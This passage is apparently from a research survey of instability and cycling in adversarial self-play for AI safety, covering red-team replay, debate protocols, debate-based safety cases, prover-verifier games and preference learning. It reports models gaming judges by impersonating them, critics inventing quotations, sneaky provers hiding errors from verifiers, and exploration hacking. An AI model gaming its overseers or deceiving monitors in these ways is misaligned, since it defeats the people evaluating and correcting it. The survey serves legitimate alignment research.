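where r_i is the reward from its latest attempt, n_i is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool and c controls how much to favour neglected items. The first term favours hard cases, and the second favours cases that have had few replays. After each replay, the new reward overwrites the old one. If it reaches a set threshold, the item leaves the pool.

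Yu and colleagues object that the defender may resist a dangerous attack once by luck. If an attack produces an unsafe reply half the time, the simpler rule has about a 50% chance of removing it at its first replay, because a single refusal can be enough. DACE records a failure only if all four replies are safe, which has a 1 in 16 chance for this attack, and one failure isn't enough for deletion.

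But both rules have a deeper limitation, because they remove attacks that the defender has learned to resist, and those are the ones it could later forget. Replay therefore works mainly as extra practice on unsolved cases, and if the defender loses a skill after the matching attacks have left the pool, replaying the pool won't reveal it. DACE partly guards against this, because deleting an attack makes its cell emptier, which raises the coverage reward for attacking there again. DACE's attacker may therefore return to old types of attack by design, so their return would not by itself be a sign of cycling. A more direct safeguard would be to keep a random sample of solved attacks and retest them regularly.

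Replay did help Safety Self-Play. On Qwen2.5-7B, six outside attack methods succeeded 2.0% of the time on average against the full system, compared with 4.2% without the priority rule and 5.1% without any replay. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether replay had prevented forgetting, because these weren't the system's own old attacks. Using separate models for the two roles raised the average to 6.2%, which is evidence against La Malfa and colleagues' argument that sharing weights holds self-play back.

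Wang and colleagues also report highly varied attacks without a reward for variety, and conclude that self-play alone is enough to produce them. However, their measure compares the wording of attacks, which can stay varied while the attacks narrow considerably. In Tava's runs, a measure based on shared three-word phrases stayed within 4% of its starting value while the encoder-based measure fell by up to half.

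### Questions that come back

Outside safety research, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call "cross-iteration mode cycling" in *R-Diverse*. They studied R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes reasoning questions and another learns to solve them. The solver answers each question several times, and the question-writer earns min(s, 1 − s), where s is the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer. This reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. The question-writer also loses reward for writing similar questions in the same batch.

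That penalty covers only the current batch, so the question-writer can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier iterations. Li and colleagues measured how often new questions resembled earlier ones. The similarity rose steadily, even as the penalty for repetition within a batch fell. R-Zero's performance on reasoning tests also levelled off or declined after about three iterations.

The measurement shows repetition, but it doesn't establish a cycle, because a question-writer that never moved on from its first few ideas would also produce questions that resemble old ones. Evidence of cycling would have to show that a type of question became rare and then returned.

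Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, stores the questions from all earlier iterations and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares questions by translating each into a short program, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as similar to one about cars and wheels if they are solved the same way. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Diverse averaged 50.7 on seven mathematics tests after three iterations and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. Since R-Diverse changes several things at once, the improvement doesn't show that repeated questions caused R-Zero's decline.

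R-Zero's payoffs differ from those in a safety game. The question-writer's reward is highest when the solver is unsure, so it gains nothing from defeating the solver completely. An old type of question brings reward again only if the solver never mastered it or has since forgotten it. The solver has no incentive to give up a correct method when the questions change, whereas the defender in the two-attack game must neglect one attack to check for the other. R-Zero's repetition is therefore weak evidence that attackers and defenders will cycle.

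A safety attacker whose reward compares attacks only within a batch could reuse attacks from earlier batches. Developers could check for this by comparing each new batch with an archive of earlier attacks, based on the underlying strategy rather than the wording.

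## Debate between models before a judge

In a game between an attacker and a defender, the attacker wins by making the defender do something unsafe, which a classifier can often recognise. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so the judge is easier to mislead than the classifier, and a debater can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### The game and the hope for honesty

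Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind, or the debate reaches a set limit. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one.

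A debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else the debaters could have raised. The debate is still informative if both play well, because a debater with a stronger argument would have used it.

Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play can then find an approximate equilibrium, that training is stable near it, and that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI trained without any safety measures. Cycling could make training unstable even if honesty wins at equilibrium.

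When debaters take turns, each hears the other side before replying, which the toy defender could not do. This removes one cause of cycling, and optimal play needs no randomness, as in chess. Irving and colleagues still describe the goal as a Nash equilibrium, because debaters speak simultaneously in some versions and a model with limited capacity may play as if part of the game were hidden from it.

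"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test in which the debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, which suggests a narrow weakness in the judge. The test supports the claim about honesty, but it gives no evidence that training would be stable, because the debaters chose pixels with a search program and did not learn.

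### How a judge's mistakes can create a cycle

Suppose debaters can argue in three styles. A thorough debater explains every step, a nitpicking one attacks small slips, and an emphatic one makes a short, confident claim. Confidence impresses the judge, who still notices when a detailed case contradicts a confident claim. Long speeches contain more slips to attack than short ones. The table gives invented win rates for the style in each row.

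| | Against thorough | Against nitpicking | Against emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Nitpicking | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Emphatic | 30% | 70% | 50% |

A debater that trains only against the latest version of itself would switch from thorough to nitpicking to emphatic arguments and back. At equilibrium, it would use each style a third of the time. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) notes that debaters can play a zero-sum debate well by keeping their regret low, but the guarantee applies to the average of their strategies over training, not to their final strategies.

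Whether this cycle makes the answers less accurate depends on whether style changes how much the judge rewards truth. Suppose a true answer adds 15 percentage points to a debater's chance of beating a false one, whatever style each debater uses. Telling the truth is then always the better choice, so training would settle on true answers while the style kept changing. But if the judge stops checking facts whenever a speech is emphatic, debaters gain nothing by telling the truth while that style prevails, and accuracy could rise and fall with the style.

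If the debaters spoke in turn, the second could see the first one's style and choose the style that beats it. Cycling would no longer be inevitable, but the second speaker would have a large advantage unrelated to the answer.

A fallible judge can also cause a steady decline without any cycle. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models by self-play on school mathematics problems, using a model judge with no answer key and no opposing debater to point out errors. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

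Adding an opponent helps only if the judge uses what it contributes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on five pairs of models, without training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work showing that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that panels of different judges may reduce the risk. A panel could also weaken a cycle if its members prefer different styles, but not if they share a bias.

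### An early self-play experiment

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions. Two copies of a model based on Llama-3-8B defended different answers, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

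The researchers first trained the model on existing debates between people and between GPT-4 debaters. During self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate from both. The researchers scored each speech by the judge's confidence at the end, then used direct preference optimisation to make the higher-scoring speech more likely, with a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They ran two rounds. For the second, they pooled the data from both rounds and trained again from the original starting model.

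After training, the judge identified the correct answer 4 percentage points more often. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultant learned to convince the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with one consultant. When it read speeches from two consultants that never saw each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, so most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides.

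Refutation seemed to matter little, since verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only an opening speech. This makes a cycle less likely, because if how persuasive a speech is depends little on what the opponent says, the debaters can be ranked by strength.

Arnesen and colleagues also had saved checkpoints of their model debate each other. The final model won 67% of its debates against the average checkpoint and 82.5% against the starting model, so it had not returned to where it began. But all the checkpoints came from the last round of training, which used a fixed set of pooled debates. Because the model was not training against an opponent that changed with every update, a cycle would have been less likely. The experiment also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether debaters learn to choose true answers.

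### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its answer and trains both roles at once. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob writes a short criticism. Both roles share the weights of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash but have different instructions. The judge is Flash Lite, a smaller, weaker model that stays frozen and gives eight verdicts on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining fraction.

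When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob present, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

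Kenton and colleagues made a cross-play matrix to see whether the players were still learning. Each saved Alice played against Bobs saved at the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% later. Alice improved against fixed Bobs until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against fixed Alices until about 25%. After that, they saw no consistent gains and no clear cycling.

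This is the most direct evidence on cycling in debate. During a cycle, each player keeps gaining against its opponent's recent versions, so the lack of consistent gains later in the run counts against a large cycle there. However, the early gains could reflect either steady progress or the first part of a cycle. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints also can't show whether the final Alice would lose to a Bob from the beginning of training. Neither this experiment nor the one by Arnesen and colleagues pairs early debaters with late ones from a run in which both sides keep learning.

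The stability also depended on cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and capping Bob's criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. They attribute Bob's advantage to speaking second, which lets Bob adapt the criticism to Alice's solution. This failure is a one-sided victory rather than a cycle. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, Alice's reward no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

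Even with the limit, Bob often used bold type, capital letters and trivial objections. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward favoured attacking them. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy back close to what it had been with the stronger judge.

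Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because developers keep only Alice's first response. By the same reasoning, Bob could cycle through styles of criticism without harming that response, as long as a correct solution is the best reply to all of them. Bob's tricks matter when they teach Alice to write for a particular critic instead of solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge.

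### The convergence claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, that debaters at such an equilibrium rarely give wrong answers, that continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and that a few errors can't cause serious harm.

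The first of these claims requires that a suitable equilibrium exist for models with realistic computing power, which Buhl and colleagues expect a mathematical proof to establish. It also requires that training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither debater can improve through small changes. As evidence of local equilibrium, developers would check that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable.

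Finally, the local equilibrium must be approximately global, so that no very different strategy would do much better. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can solve Stackelberg games when the strategies fit in a table, but they acknowledge that debate between neural networks is not such a game. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a poor local solution. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, but they call this ranking of dangers "mostly a hunch" and list no evidence for it. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

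Cycling would break the argument at the second step, because the promise of a low error rate applies to debaters near equilibrium, and a cycling pair may pass near it without staying there. Flat rewards would not reveal the problem, because two copies of the same debater always win half of their debates on average. A more useful check is one of the tests that Buhl and colleagues propose for exploration hacking, which freezes Alice, continues to train Bob, and measures whether Alice's reward falls. A large fall would show that Alice was not close to equilibrium, whether the cause was exploration hacking, cycling or a narrow weakness.

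### Would training after deployment help?

In the safety case, developers keep running debates about the agent's answers and actions after deployment, and retrain it at regular intervals to correct errors on new kinds of task. But if training causes the cycle, retraining continues it. A model released during an honest phase could move into a dishonest one, which would not happen if its weights stayed fixed.

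The safety case also needs a limit on the error rate in every phase of the cycle, because a low average doesn't rule out a phase with many errors. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 1% of its actions for four-fifths of the cycle and in 20% for the rest. The average is 4.8%. If a research run has 100 actions and sabotage requires 15 bad ones, the average run has about 5 errors and seems safe, but a run during the bad phase has about 20.

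Low regret offers some protection when the reward measures the right thing, because the agent then makes few more mistakes over time than the best fixed policy would have. In debate, though, regret compares policies only against the opponents the agent met, and those opponents may have missed its false claims.

Retraining could still limit the damage if it quickly catches dishonest answers and if single errors are harmless. Developers could also keep a checkpoint that passed a test against a fresh opponent, and return to it if newer versions did worse.

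### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the most detailed proposal for making equilibrium play honest. Its protocol addresses "obfuscated arguments", which contain an error that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but neither can find which range contains a factor. In an ordinary debate, Alice's opponent, Bob, loses because he can't point to the false claim.

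In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice predicts whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The system draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's estimates and works out whether they support the current claim.
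4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward in each round is

w · a · (m − p)

where p is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and m is 1 if the answers support the claim and 0 if they don't. Alice's prediction a is −1 for too high, +1 for too low and 0 for about right. The weight w grows from round to round. Bob receives the negative of Alice's reward. For example, if Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 but the subclaim estimates support it only 40% of the time, Alice earns an average of 0.5w by predicting that 0.9 is too high.

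Bob no longer has to find the error. If one of ten ranges contains a factor but nobody knows which, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably identify an estimate that is far from the truth, so she gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

### The stability condition and the guarantee

The protocol works well only for arguments that tolerate small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has ρ = 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step can mean a 10% chance of a wrong conclusion. When Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol may reject it,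 but a false answer still can't win on average against a good enough Bob.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The corrected theorem covers approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits first. In each one, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small number that sets how closely the assumptions must hold. If ε is 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time.

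The 5 comes from adding up several small losses. Let d be the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim, and let V = 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest Alice with stable arguments can earn at least (1 − 2ε)V on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice is wrong on a share γ of questions, Bob has a reply that limits Alice's payoff to (1 − γ)V + εV. Each player may also fall short of its best choice by α, which must be less than εV. Therefore

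(1 − 2ε)V − α ≤ Alice's payoff ≤ (1 − γ)V + εV + α

and γ is less than 5ε.

Developers can therefore judge success by Alice's payoff. If it is close to V against Bob's best reply, Alice must be answering almost all the questions correctly. But a high payoff against the current Bob is not enough, because Bob may still be adapting to an earlier Alice. Developers would need to freeze Alice and train Bob further before measuring the payoff, and even then a stronger Bob might lower it.

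The payoff may also be hard to measure. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, V is 1/256, or about 0.004, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε at 1%, each player's payoff must be within 0.00004 of the payoff from its best choice. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, it would take about 6.6 million debates to reduce the standard error to that size.

### What the leader and the follower change

The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that Bob is close to a best response whenever Alice learns. The two-attack game shows why this helps. Suppose the defender leads, and the attacker switches completely to its best trick before each defender update. With the same start and step size as before, the defender soon alternates between checking for forgeries 60% and 35% of the time, instead of spiralling towards 99%. With a step size of 0.05, it alternates between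 52% and 50%. The attacker still switches back and forth, but the defender stays close to equilibrium.

In prover-estimator debate, this arrangement stabilizes Alice, the leader, who produces the answers. The payoff test also makes it less important for the whole run to converge, because a single checkpoint of Alice that does well against a nearly optimal Bob is reliable on the questions tested, even if it came from a cycling run.

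Neither result guarantees that neural networks will find such a checkpoint. In the toy game, the follower can compute its best response exactly, but Bob has to learn one. He may also forget how to estimate claims that Alice has stopped making. The proof also uses a Bob whose size grows at least in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. A smaller Bob might leave Alice a narrow range of false claims that always earn a good payoff.

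The theorem also assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. Asking people only about small claims gives the debaters less room to persuade through style, but a systematic human error could still reward a false answer. Buhl and colleagues add that Alice could use the same term with different meanings in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim might not notice. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work, so it is unknown whether training Bob more often would prevent cycling in practice.

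## Provers trained against a verifier

The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires Alice, who gives the answers, to commit to her strategy first. In prover–verifier games, the verifier needs to commit first instead, because if the prover does, its best strategy may be to tell the verifier nothing useful.

### What each player earns

In the game that Kirchner and colleagues designed for language models, the verifier gives each solution a score V. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and learns to increase

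log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A small extra term keeps the scores close to zero.

A single larger model plays both provers, following different instructions. For each problem and role, it writes a batch of solutions, and the system subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. If v is the result, the reward is

R = c · k · v if v > 0, and −1 otherwise

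where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and k is +1 for the helpful prover and −1 for the sneaky one. A wrong solution that scores 2 points above average earns the sneaky prover 2 and costs the helpful prover 2. A below-average solution earns −1 whether or not it is correct. The helpful prover can therefore do better with a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average (−0.5) than with a correct but unconvincing one (−1). Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first on purpose, because they found that it helped training converge.

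### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler version. A single prover argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, whether or not that is true, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. Their goals align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the game is general-sum and the order of play can change the outcome.

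A verifier is reliable if some prover can convince it to answer yes whenever yes is correct, and no prover can convince it to answer yes when yes is incorrect. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game between prover and verifier, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn which problem they face.

| Order of play | Does equilibrium mean reliable checking? | What can go wrong |
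|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before seeing the problem (two versions) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | Not always | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses first, then the verifier, then both see the problem | No | Prover sends uninformative messages |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing (four versions) | No | Verifier picks the right answer and checks nothing |

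A prover that goes first has a reason to hide information. Suppose half of the true answers are yes, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages reveal the true answer, the verifier gives yes a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, and the prover's average loss is infinite. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier's best response is to give yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is one bit.

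When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is a stalemate in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. The prover gains nothing by sending real proofs to a verifier that ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading noise. A verifier that commits first can break the stalemate by adopting a sound way of checking, because the prover's best response is then to send real proofs.

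In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that the verifier-first result depends on restrictions, including a prover that always sends the same message for a given problem. Language models normally sample their outputs, which breaks this restriction. Without the restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium may be unreliable, and a reliable prover-verifier pair may not be an equilibrium. They restore the link between equilibrium and reliability by scoring the players on their worst case instead of their average, since the average loss can be low even when the verifier always fails on a rare kind of problem.

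### Does committing first prevent cycling?

Going first can also stabilise training if the leader's updates take the follower's reaction into account. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader the update direction

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) · (dr/dx)

where f is the leader's loss, x its strategy, and y = r(x) the follower's best response. The first term is the effect of changing x while the follower stands still, and the second is the effect of the follower's reaction. Ordinary simultaneous training uses only the first. When Fiez and colleagues trained GANs with both terms, the cycling that often affects simultaneous training disappeared. Their guarantee covers only runs that start close enough to a stable solution, and the leader must learn more slowly than the follower.

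Learning speed alone doesn't make a player the leader. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy game in which the verifier adapts much faster than the prover. They proved that the prover learns to send real proofs if it uses only the first term, but uninformative messages if it uses both terms.

For language models, the second term is impractical to compute. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a verifier using it would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. Kirchner and colleagues instead train the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns, which gives the prover a fixed target. This matters because, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating an opponent as part of the environment is valid only while the opponent is frozen. But the verifier still learns only from past provers, so it could switch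 back and forth like the toy defender. Protection against cycling therefore has to come mainly from the verifier's training data.

### The 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues published their experiment in July 2024. They took a standard set of school mathematics problems, added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, and gave half to the prover and half to the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

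Each round first trains a verifier, then trains the prover against it by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. The prover's training continues until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then return to their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds and the sneaky prover needed more steps to catch up. The helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round, perhaps because the two roles share weights. The paper also reports that the method achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone.

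To test whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, and by the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only for correctness.

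Human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that the mistakes became subtler. But this result comes from a pilot study in which 10 contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice should have had the opposite effect.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went much the same way with verifiers of up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

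### How old solutions can prevent a cycle

Each new verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with an equal share for each earlier round. Because the verifier restarts every round, it gets information about earlier provers only from these solutions.

Suppose the sneaky prover can hide a mistake in a percentage or in a unit conversion, and percentages are easier, so it uses them first. A verifier trained only on the latest solutions would learn to catch percentage mistakes, and the prover would switch to units. The next verifier would be trained from scratch on unit mistakes alone, so it would not learn to catch percentage mistakes. The prover, also restarted, would then rediscover them. If the training mix contains both kinds of mistake, a capable enough verifier can learn to catch both, and the prover has to find a third kind.

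OpenAI reports that an exploit stops working once it enters the verifier's training data, which forces the prover to explore new strategies. However, the researchers didn't publish a comparison with verifiers trained only on the latest solutions, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also tuned the mix for the thousandth-size verifier according to whether its robustness rose across rounds, so that rise is partly a result of the tuning, though they reused the mix for other sizes without retuning it.

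Training the verifier on old solutions doesn't help if it learns to recognise their author instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score if a solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty if it doesn't. From round 1 to round 3, the sneaky prover needed fewer and fewer steps to succeed, and the number rose again only from round 5. The researchers suggest that the two provers had quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking their solutions. A small classifier could also tell them apart throughout this run, but it did little better than chance by the last round of the main run. The verifier became easier to fool for a while, but the researchers didn't report that old mistakes returned, which a cycle would require.

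### New sneaky provers against saved verifiers

The sneaky prover's slower progress in the main experiment could have come from sharing weights with the helpful prover rather than from a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ran a version of the fresh-attacker test. They froze verifiers from five rounds and trained separate sneaky provers against them, using the main reward, the alternative reward, or the verifier's score alone.

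The new provers generally needed more steps to beat later verifiers. After round 0, 8,000 steps were not enough for any of them to beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. With two of the three rewards, they could still beat the verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

This is evidence against a large cycle, but the test could miss a narrow weakness. With the main and alternative rewards, a new prover succeeded only if 95% of its solutions were wrong and they scored as high on average as the helpful prover's. A prover that fooled the verifier on only one type of problem could fall well short of that average.

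How hard the new prover trains also matters. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, with a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, as the verifier. Sonnet succeeded in 6% of 198 runs, and in 9% when told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Sonnet had no training against this verifier, so these figures don't show how often a trained prover would succeed.

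Anil and colleagues had run a similar test on small neural networks. The prover told the verifier where to look in an image, and the verifier decided whether the image contained a blue plus sign. The researchers froze the verifier, then trained the prover further and optimised its messages directly. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

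Looking at the indicated spot is a good check whatever the prover does, so the verifier gains nothing by abandoning it. Even so, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The fluctuations could be noise or forgetting, and a developer who kept the last checkpoint might have got a worse verifier.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

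Kirchner and colleagues' prover has to both solve the problem and explain its solution clearly, which lowers its accuracy. They call this loss a legibility tax. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried to avoid it by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and training a translator to rewrite its solutions. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and argues for a different one.

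Kim and Lee prove that in a verifier-first equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. Conversely, any faithful translator and verifier with these properties form part of such an equilibrium.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, the faithful translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

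The researchers didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. In an example from round 8, the translator works out that a library lent 42 books one day and 126 the next, then gives the total as 168 without writing down the addition. This solution is shorter than the translator's first version, but the reader has to do the addition.

Freezing the solver limits the harm a cycle could do. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so a cycle would mostly change the explanations. But the verifier's training gives less weight to early rounds than in the 2024 experiment, because each round's solutions get twice the weight of the previous round's. After eight rounds, the latest translators supply half the training examples and those from round 1 supply 0.4%. If 0.4% is too little for the verifier to keep catching a trick from round 1, that trick could work again.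 Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1, but don't give the same comparison for later rounds.

### Did verifiers lose ground against earlier provers?

None of these studies reports a verifier getting worse against earlier provers, but they also report no test designed to detect this. Kirchner and colleagues tested saved verifiers against new sneaky provers, and measured how well each verifier identified correct solutions by the helpful prover from the same round. Neither test paired a verifier from a late round with a prover from an early one.

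Hammond and Adam-Day used a similar training plan for checking Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In each of eight rounds, they retrained both from scratch on data from all previous rounds. The best versions of the game improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, but the researchers didn't compare late verifiers with early provers either. In some runs, the verifier accepted fewer and fewer programs. This also happened to the verifier trained alone, so the decline doesn't require a game between learners.

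The missing comparison would be easy to make, because developers already store the old provers' solutions for training. They could hold some back and have each new verifier score them. If a verifier missed mistakes that an earlier one had caught, developers could increase the share of old solutions in the training data. If that made it worse at catching newer mistakes, the verifier would probably be too small to learn all the checks at once.

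## Preference games, where the payoff itself can be cyclic

A large enough verifier can learn to catch old and new mistakes together, but extra capacity can't remove a cycle that comes from people's combined preferences.

### Three voters and three answers

Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues give an equivalent example. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 1954 showing that groups can have cyclic preferences even when none of their members do.

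An ordinary reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that A beats B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ turns the difference into a probability. To get all three majorities right, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the training data compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for each pair.

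The scores also depend on which answers the data contain. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If half of those answers are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, the average win rates are 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C. A policy trained on these scores would move towards C. New data would then consist mostly of C, which B beats, so the next reward model would score B highest, and the one after that would score A highest. Refitting the reward model to each new policy can produce a cycle, even though each reward model ranks the answers consistently.

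A preference model avoids this problem by taking both answers as input. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version in which swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, and explains that this version can represent cycles.

### Why the solution is a mixture

In Nash learning from human feedback, one policy's payoff against another is the probability that people prefer its answer. The solution is the policy with the best worst case:

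π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. Every policy has a 50% chance of beating a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, and the solution guarantees a win rate of 50%.

For the three voters, the table gives the win rate of the answer in each row.

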